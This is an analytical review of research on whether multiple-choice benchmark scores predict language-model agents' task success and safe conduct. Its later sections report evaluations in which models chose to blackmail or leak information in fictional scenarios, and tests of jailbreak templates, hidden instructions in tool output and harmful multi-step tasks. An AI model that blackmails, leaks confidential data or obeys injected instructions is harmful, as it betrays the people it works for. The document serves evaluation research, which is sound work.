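A model that gets a question right without seeing it may be relying on clues in the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the options from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC's Challenge Set. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common letter would. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%.

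Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. To look for memorised answers, they used prompts that only a model familiar with the question could get right. One showed the question with the correct answer printed beside all four letters, so a model had to remember which letter was correct. On nearly all of these prompts, the models did no better than the baseline. Next, the researchers had the models judge each option on its own. Accuracy was usually lower than when the models saw the options together, which suggests they also compared the options, for instance by looking for the odd one out.

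Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. They examined 43 ARC items on which Llama 2 had chosen the correct answer after inventing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. A model that works out the question and then answers it is using some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that 12 newer reasoning models also used a mixture of methods, recalling facts and eliminating options as well as spotting patterns.

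In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model can pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this and tested it on new items. It scored 39% on MMLU and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 41%, about four times chance, up from 23% before the training.

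The clues are therefore available to a model, but a model that can see the question may not need them. Shuffling the options does not remove the clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which three models answered 400 legal questions without seeing the question text. Their accuracy averaged over all four positions of the correct answer differed by at most 2.2 percentage points from their accuracy with the original order.

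### Hiding the options

Chandak and colleagues also removed the options and let models answer each question freely. A second model then checked whether each answer meant the same thing as the correct one, a method called answer matching.

They first tried it on hard mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A small model doing the matching scored 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the tested model had picked the correct option but could not produce the correct answer without the options.

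Next, they compared 17 models on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many questions do not have a single correct answer without the options, so the researchers kept only 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%.

The models' rankings also changed, and some of the changes were statistically significant. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell sharply on GPQA-Diamond, and R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell sharply on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune models like these three for chat, which may help them write good answers. A shop that compared models only by their multiple-choice scores could therefore underrate one that replies to customers better.

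These results apply best to science and mathematics, because questions in those fields more often had a single correct answer and so were kept. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or a response that gave several answers at once.

### Errors in the questions and answer keys

A knowledgeable model can also lose marks because the test contains errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, 57% of the questions checked were faulty, and 33% had a wrong answer marked as correct. For example, the marked answer to a question about how to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

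Many errors arose when software copied questions from their sources. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the original option D was lost. Other questions lack necessary information, such as one in econometrics that refers to "equation 16" without printing it. The law questions are based on American law but aren't labeled as such, which could mislead a shop in another country that wants an agent to understand consumer rights.

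The faults had a large effect on scores in the subjects with the most faulty questions. When only the sound virology questions were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 60% to 91%, and GPT-4 fell from joint third to last of ten models. But only about 43 virology questions were sound, and three more correct answers would have put GPT-4 level with the leaders. A wrong answer key mostly penalises every model that knows the right answer, which lowers the highest score they can reach but does not necessarily change their order.

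HellaSwag has more widespread problems. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit the 10,042 items that evaluators usually use, and people reviewed a sample of its judgements. In 85.1% of the items, at least one wrong ending was implausible on its own, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". The audit also found that 8.0% of items had more than one correct ending, and in 1.1% the ending marked as correct was not the best one.

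Implausible endings let a model do well without understanding the scene. When the auditors removed the scene, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Ten models all got the same 18% of items right without the scene. A 2018 model wrote the fake endings, and today's models can spot them much more easily.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a test's questions were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer to a question it could not otherwise have solved. MMLU's questions came from free websites, so a developer that trains a model on web text can include them by accident.

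Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web instead. It looked up each question in 12 tests together with its correct answer. GPT-5 then judged whether any page in the results contained the item in the same or nearly the same words. A page that only stated the relevant fact did not count. By this measure, 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, are online.

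The researchers then compared models' accuracy on items that were online with their accuracy on the rest. The models tended to do better on the online items, which could mean they had memorised some of them. This doesn't prove memorisation, because the items that people copy onto websites might be easier to begin with, and an item can be online without being in a particular model's training data.

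The detector also makes mistakes. People searched online for 229 of the questions and agreed with the detector on 71% of them. It was right about 86% of the questions it flagged, but it missed many that people found. The true share of questions online is therefore probably higher than the share it flagged.

Other evidence on memorisation is mixed. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on faulty law and logic questions as on sound ones. A model that matches a wrong answer key may have memorised it, but some of the faulty questions were only unclear and had the right answer marked. On HellaSwag, the models often made the same wrong choice after the scene was removed, which memory of the correct endings cannot explain.

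Balepur and colleagues measured contamination and also checked each item against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exam questions. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two of the rules. Removing badly written questions changed the models' ranking more than removing questions at random did.

### Ranking models with a flawed test

These experiments give good reasons to distrust a score as a measure of what a model knows. The score may still be useful for choosing between models, because a test can overstate every model's knowledge and still rank the best one first. Chandak and colleagues accept this in principle, although their rankings changed when they removed the answer options.

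The audit's figures for HellaSwag can be used to rank ten models twice, once with the scene and once without it. The two rankings are almost identical (ρ of about 0.99), and only two models near the bottom change places. Eight of the ten are small models of similar size, so the agreement does not come only from large models beating small ones. HellaSwag is therefore a poor measure of common sense about what happens next in a scene. It still ranks these models consistently, perhaps because better training improves both their grasp of the scene and their ability to recognise badly written text.

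*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* says HellaSwag can be useful alongside other tests, but advises against choosing a model by it alone. Its usefulness also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Accuracy among the ten models ranged from 41% to 87%, but two leading models may differ by only one or two points, and reordering the options or changing the scoring method could reverse that difference.

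All of these experiments compare one set of answers to test questions with another. None of them had a model look up an order, issue a refund or decide whether to admit a mistake. Researchers have to run the same models as agents to find out whether the scores predict such behavior.

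## Correlations between test scores and success at agent tasks

Researchers disagree about how well models' test scores predict their success at agent tasks. Some have predicted agents' scores to within a few percentage points, while others have found correlations near zero or negative. Much of the disagreement is due to which models they compared and which questions they used.

### Predicting the scores of stronger agents

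A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so a few underlying abilities might account for most of the scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) bases a prediction method on this idea, and its results are the strongest evidence that ordinary tests can predict success at agent tasks.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzed the scores of 77 open, pretrained-only models on eight tests. These included multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC's Challenge Set, but also GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs. The paper summarized the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then further sums, each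 uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The next two gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%.

Combining tests also helps because each one distinguishes between models only within a certain range of ability. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, HellaSwag scores rise from 27% to 70%, while MMLU scores stay at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Among stronger models, MMLU shows the larger differences. Llama 3 70B leads Llama 3 8B by 13 points on MMLU but only 6 on HellaSwag.

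For the agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used 27 models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on seven ordinary tests and its published results on AgentBench or AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks.
2. They set aside the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark.
3. They extracted three components from the test scores of the remaining, weaker models.
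4. They fitted a curve that links these components to the weaker models' agent scores.
5. They computed the same components for the models they had set aside and used the curve to predict those models' agent scores.

The curve is S-shaped because a success rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1:

$$\hat{y} = h\,\sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

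Here *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub> and *S*<sub>3</sub> are a model's three components, the *β*s and *α* come from the fit, and *h* adjusts the height of the curve and was 1 in most cases. Predicted success rises from 12% to 27% when the sum in brackets goes from −2 to −1, and from 27% to 50% when it goes from −1 to 0. Equal gains in test scores can therefore accompany unequal gains in the agent's success rate.

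Ruan and colleagues held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. They plot the predicted scores against the actual ones and judge the predictions accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the models used for the fit. Predicting a score beyond the range of the data is harder than predicting which model will score highest.

But Ruan and colleagues tested their agent predictions on only two held-out models for one benchmark and one model for the other. They also ran a stricter test, publishing predictions in May 2024 and checking them that September on 20 newer models. The checks they report cover arithmetic, word puzzles and other question sets, but no agent tasks.

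The result also doesn't show that MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC would have been enough to predict agent scores. On both agent benchmarks, the fitted curve gives a lot of weight to HumanEval, where the model has to write code that works. It also gives weight to MMLU on AgentBench and to GSM8K on AgentBoard. The 27 models' MMLU scores also varied widely, from 26% for Dolly 2 to 86% for GPT-4. A business choosing an agent today would rarely have to choose between models that far apart.

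### A hundred selected questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of prediction on 14 models much closer in ability, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. They wanted a cheap substitute for agent tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent 500 real bug reports from software projects and checks whether its code changes fix the bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, each task costs about $1.19, or nearly $600 for the whole benchmark. Most ordinary test questions cost less than 2 cents.

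The other three agent benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. GAIA's research questions require browsing and tools, SWE-bench Multimodal's bug reports include screenshots and diagrams, and SWT-Bench requires the agent to write a test that exposes a bug. All 14 models ran in the same harness, so differences between harnesses could not distort the comparison.

Song and colleagues pooled 59,714 items from 19 ordinary benchmarks and chose 100 of them for each agent benchmark. They picked some items only because models' results on them correlated, positively or negatively, with the models' agent scores. For the others, they also considered how much the item contributed to the main differences between models across the whole pool. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's agent score from its results on the 100 items.

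To test the method, they predicted each model's score after choosing the items and fitting the regression with only the other 13 models.

| Agent benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation ρ | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
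| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The small error on SWE-bench Verified is only weak evidence of good prediction. For comparison, Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard method that selects items and fits their weights together. Its predictions put the models in nearly random order on this benchmark (ρ = 0.15), yet they were off by only 2.8 points on average. The models' real scores must be so close together that even poor predictions have a small average error. The rank correlation and the share of correctly ordered pairs are more useful to a business choosing between two models, and SWE-bench Verified has the worst results of the four benchmarks on both.

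SWE-bench Verified contains only text and code, but 65 of the 100 items selected to predict scores on it involve images. Of these, 29 are picture puzzles and 34 ask about images of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that the leading models differ most on such items, whereas most of them already answer the ordinary coding and planning questions correctly. Questions can therefore predict success at tasks they do not resemble, as tests of general ability predict how well people do at work.

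But such a prediction could fail without warning. If a developer trained its next model on many more images, the model might get better at picture puzzles, which would raise its predicted coding score even if it were no better at coding. Song and colleagues warn that prediction errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used, and they advise updating that set from time to time.

Selecting from such a large pool also risks picking items that correlate with agent scores only by chance. Suppose 60,000 items were unrelated to agent skill, and a random six of 13 models answered each one correctly. There are 1,716 ways to choose six models out of 13, so on about 35 items, the six models that answered correctly would happen to be the six best agents. On about 35 others, they would be the six worst, and these items would look just as useful because a strong negative correlation also counts. Together,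 these items would fill most of a 100-item test that appeared to predict the 13 models' scores very well.

When Lasso was fitted to all 14 models, it reproduced their order on SWE-bench Verified perfectly, but the correlation fell to 0.15 when it had to predict models it had not seen. The figures in the table avoid this overfitting because the items were chosen without using data from the model being predicted.

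These correlations still come from only 14 models, which are not independent. Eleven have at least one relative from the same developer in the set, as with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When one of these was left out, the models used to choose the items usually included its relative. Even if all 14 were unrelated, a correlation of 0.67 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

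The result for SWE-bench Verified also depends on how the regression was fitted. Song and colleagues fitted it to many random resamplings of each benchmark's tasks to reduce noise. Without the resampling, ρ drops from 0.67 to 0.39 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.81 to 0.66 on average over the four benchmarks.

*PACE* is also poor evidence for using a model's overall MMLU score to predict success at agent tasks, because the selection left out nearly all of MMLU. MMLU supplied 47% of the pool, but at most seven of the 100 items selected for any agent benchmark, and none of those selected for SWT-Bench.

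### Weak and negative correlations

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about ordinary tests. It aimed to help developers judge during pretraining whether a model would later make a good agent, and it first checked whether existing tests could do this.

One study compared 12 models: DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, LongCat-Flash, Seed-OSS-36B, Seed 1.6 Thinking and Devstral Small. The ordinary tests were MMLU, GSM8K and MATH (both mathematics), EvalPlus (programming) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and the shop and airline parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Most of the 20 correlations between an ordinary test and an agent test were negative, and they were generally weak.

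Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse than many other models on Terminal-Bench. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet GLM-4.5 matched them both on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly on EvalPlus but very well on both parts of τ²-bench.

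GLM-4.5, LongCat-Flash and Kimi K2 each did well on several agent benchmarks, so the models' agent results were not simply erratic. This suggests that some models have a general strength at agent work that the ordinary tests did not measure.

Several features of the comparison could have weakened the correlations. The ordinary test scores are for models just after pretraining, while the agent scores are for the finished versions, so differences in the quality of later training would weaken the relationship. A shop would normally look at the finished model's scores, so this comparison is a less favorable test of MMLU than the shop's own would be. Qin and colleagues also took the ordinary scores from developers' own reports, so some results were missing and the test conditions may have differed. By contrast, a 2026 audit covered in the next section found a correlation of +0.60 between test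 scores and success at customer service tasks.

Qin and colleagues then built their own test from records of successful work by agents and people. Most of its items are multiple-choice. In one type, the model reads the first steps of an attempt to fix a bug and chooses the next step. The right answer might be to run a script again to see whether the bug is gone, while the wrong answers are steps that make sense only later. In another type, the model picks the correct plan for installing software, and the wrong plans have steps missing, added or out of order.

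Scores on these items had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified. If that result holds up, the multiple-choice format doesn't prevent a test from predicting agents' success, and the content of the questions matters more.

The comparison between the new test and the old ones was unfair because they were not run on the same set of models. Qin and colleagues could not run their items on LongCat-Flash, Seed 1.6 Thinking, Qwen3-235B or Qwen3-32B, because the developers had not released the pretrained versions. The results for the new test therefore exclude Qwen3-235B, which had the highest MMLU score and was one of the clearest mismatches. Showing that the new items predict better would require comparing both tests on the same models.

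### Narrow ranges of scores

Differences in the spread of scores help reconcile the positive and negative findings. The 27 models that Ruan and colleagues used for agent tasks have MMLU scores with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Most of the MMLU scores in *APTBench* lie between 80 and 90. Scores spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

This is the range restriction that complicates research on hiring. If *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the restricted group's spread on the test divided by the full group's spread, the correlation to expect in the restricted group is

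$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

The formula assumes that a one-point difference in test score goes with the same average difference in agent success in both the narrow and the wide group. It also assumes that agent success varies as much among models with the same test score in the narrow group as in the wide one.

If agent success has a standard deviation of 20 points across a full group of models and correlates at 0.8 with MMLU, differences in MMLU account for a spread of 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, and everything else accounts for √(1 − 0.8²) × 20 = 12 points. Among models whose MMLU scores are only a fifth as spread out (*u* = 0.2), the part associated with MMLU shrinks to 3.2 points, but the rest stays at 12. The total spread is then √(3.2² + 12²), or about 12.4 points, and the correlation falls to 3.2/12.4, or about 0.26.

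The table shows the result for other starting values.

| Correlation in the full group | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.2 | *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

We should therefore expect a weak correlation among leading models even if MMLU predicts agent success well across all models. The example is also consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that models with almost equal MMLU scores differed greatly in agent success, because narrowing the range of test scores removes only the differences in success that correlate with those scores.

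The value of 0.8 is an assumption, since none of these studies measured the correlation between MMLU alone and agent success over the full range. The formula also treats the relationship as a straight line, while Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve. Where that curve is steep, a few points on the tests correspond to a larger difference in agent success, so the correlation would shrink less than the formula predicts.

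Range restriction alone cannot explain the negative correlations, because in the formula *r*′ always has the same sign as *r*, however small *u* gets. Chance can account for the change of sign. If the true correlation is 0.26, a random sample of 12 models will have a negative correlation about a fifth of the time, and a smaller sample more often. Many of the 20 correlations can also turn negative together because they all come from the same dozen models, so one model with high test scores and poor agent results lowers several at once.

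Errors in test scores matter more when models score close together. A shift of a point or two from a different prompt or scoring method hardly matters when models range from 26% to 86%, but it could completely reorder six models that score between 86% and 88%.

The choice of models might even produce a true negative correlation. Researchers tend to include models that are notable for something. They may include a model with modest general knowledge because it is an excellent coding agent, which might be true of Devstral Small, and a model with modest agent skills because it tops the knowledge tests. They tend to leave out models that are mediocre at both. Within such a sample, models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other, even if the two abilities are positively correlated across all models. Developers with limited computing power may also have to choose between training for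 knowledge and training for agent work. Twelve models are too few to distinguish these explanations from chance.

The models in *PACE* were also close in ability, but Song and colleagues could predict their order fairly well by looking for test items on which those models still differ. An overall MMLU score combines such items with thousands that nearly every leading model gets right, so the totals differ very little. A shop choosing between a leading model and one that scores 50% on MMLU can expect the leading model to complete more refunds. If its candidates score 86% and 88%, the difference gives it very little reason to prefer either.

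### Ability or model size

Another problem with correlations across very different models is that the models also differ in size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" researchers extract from test scores are often stand-ins for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger models tend to do better on all the tests, so a statistical method given only the scores will find this common pattern first, and researchers may call it general ability.

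Kearns examined 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including spotting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted.

Kearns used the method of Ruan and colleagues and obtained a first component that accounted for at least 73% of the variation, whichever task was left out. In the case described in detail, a curve based on model size explained 53% of the differences between models on that component. Kearns also tried factor analysis, which psychologists use on human test results. Unlike principal component analysis, it separates what the tests have in common from errors specific to each test, such as those caused by confusing wording. The main factor accounted for 72% of the shared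 variation, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In simplified form,

$$z_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik}\,c_{jk} + e_{ij}, \qquad c_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + \varepsilon_{jk}$$

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>* is model *j*'s score on task *i*, after a transformation that corrects for guessing and straightens the S-shaped curve. The score depends on the model's capabilities *c<sub>jk</sub>*, how much the task draws on each one (*L<sub>ik</sub>*), and an error *e<sub>ij</sub>*. Each capability depends on the number of parameters *n<sub>j</sub>* and a remainder *ε<sub>jk</sub>*, so two models of equal size can differ.

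This model produced three substantial factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The largest is strongest on simple counting and reading tables, the second on tasks such as understanding sarcasm and everyday causes, and the smallest on tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Kearns takes this as evidence that the single general factor was an illusion created by size. But a version with the transformed scores and without size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so transforming the scores, rather than including size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

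Kearns then compared how well the methods predict scores on a held-out task. He fitted each method to the lower-scoring 80% of models on that task and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task about the order of events.

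Size alone gave poor predictions, which shows that test scores reflect a good deal besides size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 between tasks also supports this conclusion, as do the results for the dominant component and factor, where size left about half of the differences unexplained.

None of the tasks involved an agent, so Kearns did not test whether model size also explains correlations with agent success. If it does, a high score would still predict success when a shop compares a large model with a small one. But the score would add less to what the shop could already guess from the models' sizes, and would be a weaker guide when the models are the same size. Researchers could check this by comparing agents built on models of similar size, but several leading companies do not publish their models' sizes.

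### A single index for the leading models

Buyers who do not want to weigh dozens of separate scores can look at the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into this single scale, and a higher number means a more capable model. Like the components that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto extracted, the index can cover both weak and strong models and is less affected by the quirks of any one test.

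Range restriction affects an index of overall ability as much as it affects MMLU. Even a rough index should separate good agents from bad ones across several years of models. But it can't help a shop choose between two models with the same score, and one of them could still complete many more refunds than the other.

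## Correlations between test scores and safe or honest conduct

A shop whose agent can complete refunds still needs to know how the agent will behave while doing so. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on knowledge tests, customer service tasks and tests of harmful behaviour. Their results can therefore be used to check whether knowledge scores relate to conduct in the same way as to task success.

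### Knowledge scores and three kinds of behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. They did not rely on the developers' own scores. Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the researchers combined the results into a knowledge composite:

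$$K_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_j - \bar{m}}{s_m} + \frac{g_j - \bar{g}}{s_g}\right)$$

Here *m<sub>j</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>* are model *j*'s scores on MMLU and GPQA, a bar marks the average across models, and *s* is the standard deviation. A model that is one standard deviation above average on MMLU and half a standard deviation below on GPQA has a composite of 0.25. GPQA would dominate the composite without this standardisation, because the models' GPQA scores are about twice as spread out.

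They then compared the composite with three outside measures. The first was each model's success on 40 customer service tasks from the shop part of τ²-bench. For the second, they put each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and counted how many of its 100 decisions involved neither. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The third was resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals. They tested this with 50 forbidden requests, each placed in three published jailbreak templates, one of which asks the model to play a character.

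In July 2026, Wang and colleagues added newer models and repeated the two safety measures, but not the customer service tasks. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with the composite. A positive figure means models with more knowledge did better or behaved more safely.

| Outside measure | First set of models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service tasks completed | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
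| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Models with more knowledge completed more of the shop's tasks. They were also more likely to blackmail or leak in the first set, but this tendency was much weaker in the expanded set. The scenarios are invented, and none of the three measures records whether an agent lies to a customer about a failed refund.

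### How much the correlations could change

Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew 21 models at random from the 21, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation each time. For the correlation of −0.44, the middle 95% of the results ran from −0.85 to +0.09, so the first set is compatible with a strong tendency for knowledgeable models to behave worse and with no tendency at all. For the correlation of −0.16, the range was −0.54 to +0.22.

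The weakening could be due to chance. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07, but the interval for the change from the first set to the expanded one includes zero. Before collecting the last 13 models, the researchers predicted that the combined correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. The rise from +0.08 to +0.34 for jailbreaks could also be due to chance.

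The contrast between task success and conduct is better supported. At least among the 20 models with both results, a high knowledge score was a much better sign of completed tasks than of safe behaviour in the scenarios. Knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with completing tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The interval for the gap between these correlations runs from 0.49 to 1.48, and the gap stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 when any one developer's models were left out.

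In the same audit, an early correlation between two safety tests disappeared when more models were added, which shows how misleading a small sample can be. R-Judge gives a model records of what other agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks of several steps and scores how much of them it completes. With seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge did more of the harmful work on AgentHarm (ρ = −0.64), which suggested a trade-off between treating harmless behaviour fairly and refusing harmful requests. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

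When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven models from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated measures would reach that level about as often by chance. MMLU's correlation with the share of harmless records that a model recognised also changed with the sample, falling from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. If a shop tests seven candidates and finds that the most knowledgeable ones behave worst, the result holds for those seven but is very weak evidence about models in general.

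### Safety tests that track general capability

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), found much stronger relationships. It compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models, and many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the computing power used in training. These included TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a set of questions on moral judgement. Tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

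Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety. A model that has learned more facts will probably repeat fewer misconceptions and so score higher on TruthfulQA, but that does not make it more likely to tell a customer that the payment system is down.

The newer audit found that R-Judge's correlation with MMLU across 20 models depended on how R-Judge was scored. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of harmless records it recognises, correlated with MMLU at +0.71. Specificity, which is the share of harmless records recognised, correlated at only +0.16. A developer could therefore report a better R-Judge score for a more knowledgeable model that was no better at recognising harmless records.

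R-Judge's official score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. It correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, but it has a flaw of its own. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A safety index that measured only refusals would have a similar problem, because a model that refused everything could come first. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that addresses this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the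 share of similar harmless requests it answers. The company reports the result separately from its index of general capability.

Tests in which the model acts seem to depend less on knowledge than tests in which it judges. In the scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models, GPQA has a rank correlation of about +0.12 with safety on AgentHarm and about +0.30 with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material a tool returns. Both figures use the developers' own GPQA scores and have the same wide uncertainty as the other correlations.

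Weak models can also look safe on AgentHarm because it counts a failed attempt at harm as safe behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have looked safe partly because it couldn't complete the harmful tasks.

### Comparing models with the same level of knowledge

Suppose knowledgeable models do better on a safety test and also complete more refunds. The two results will then correlate even if the safety test measures nothing else that matters for refunds. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two measures are related after removing the part that a third measure can predict:

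$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the safety score correlates at 0.5 with task success and at 0.7 with knowledge, and knowledge correlates at 0.6 with task success, then knowledge accounts for most of the 0.5 correlation. The partial correlation between the safety score and task success, controlling for knowledge, is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6)/√(0.51 × 0.64), or about 0.14.

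In a close variant, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each measure, used the knowledge ranks to predict the other two ranks, and correlated the two sets of prediction errors. The table gives their results for three agent-safety tests on 19 to 21 models, with specificity as the score for R-Judge.

| Safety test | Customer service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
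|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the +0.72 is statistically significant. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation between them is unsurprising. AgentHarm's correlation with blackmail and leaks was only +0.13. A shop worried that customers will talk its agent into something harmful would learn more from a test of such requests than from MMLU, but it might learn little from that test about what the agent does with confidential records.

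Even the +0.72 is uncertain. Models from the same company may behave alike, so the researchers resampled whole developers instead of single models, which gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models also had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would drop to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

The other figures are too imprecise to rule out a relationship. With 18 models, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger. For AgentHarm and customer service tasks, the interval runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so a strong negative relationship is possible. The adjustment also removes only what MMLU and GPQA measure, so the results still include any differences in planning or tool use that those scores don't capture.

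### Differences between developers

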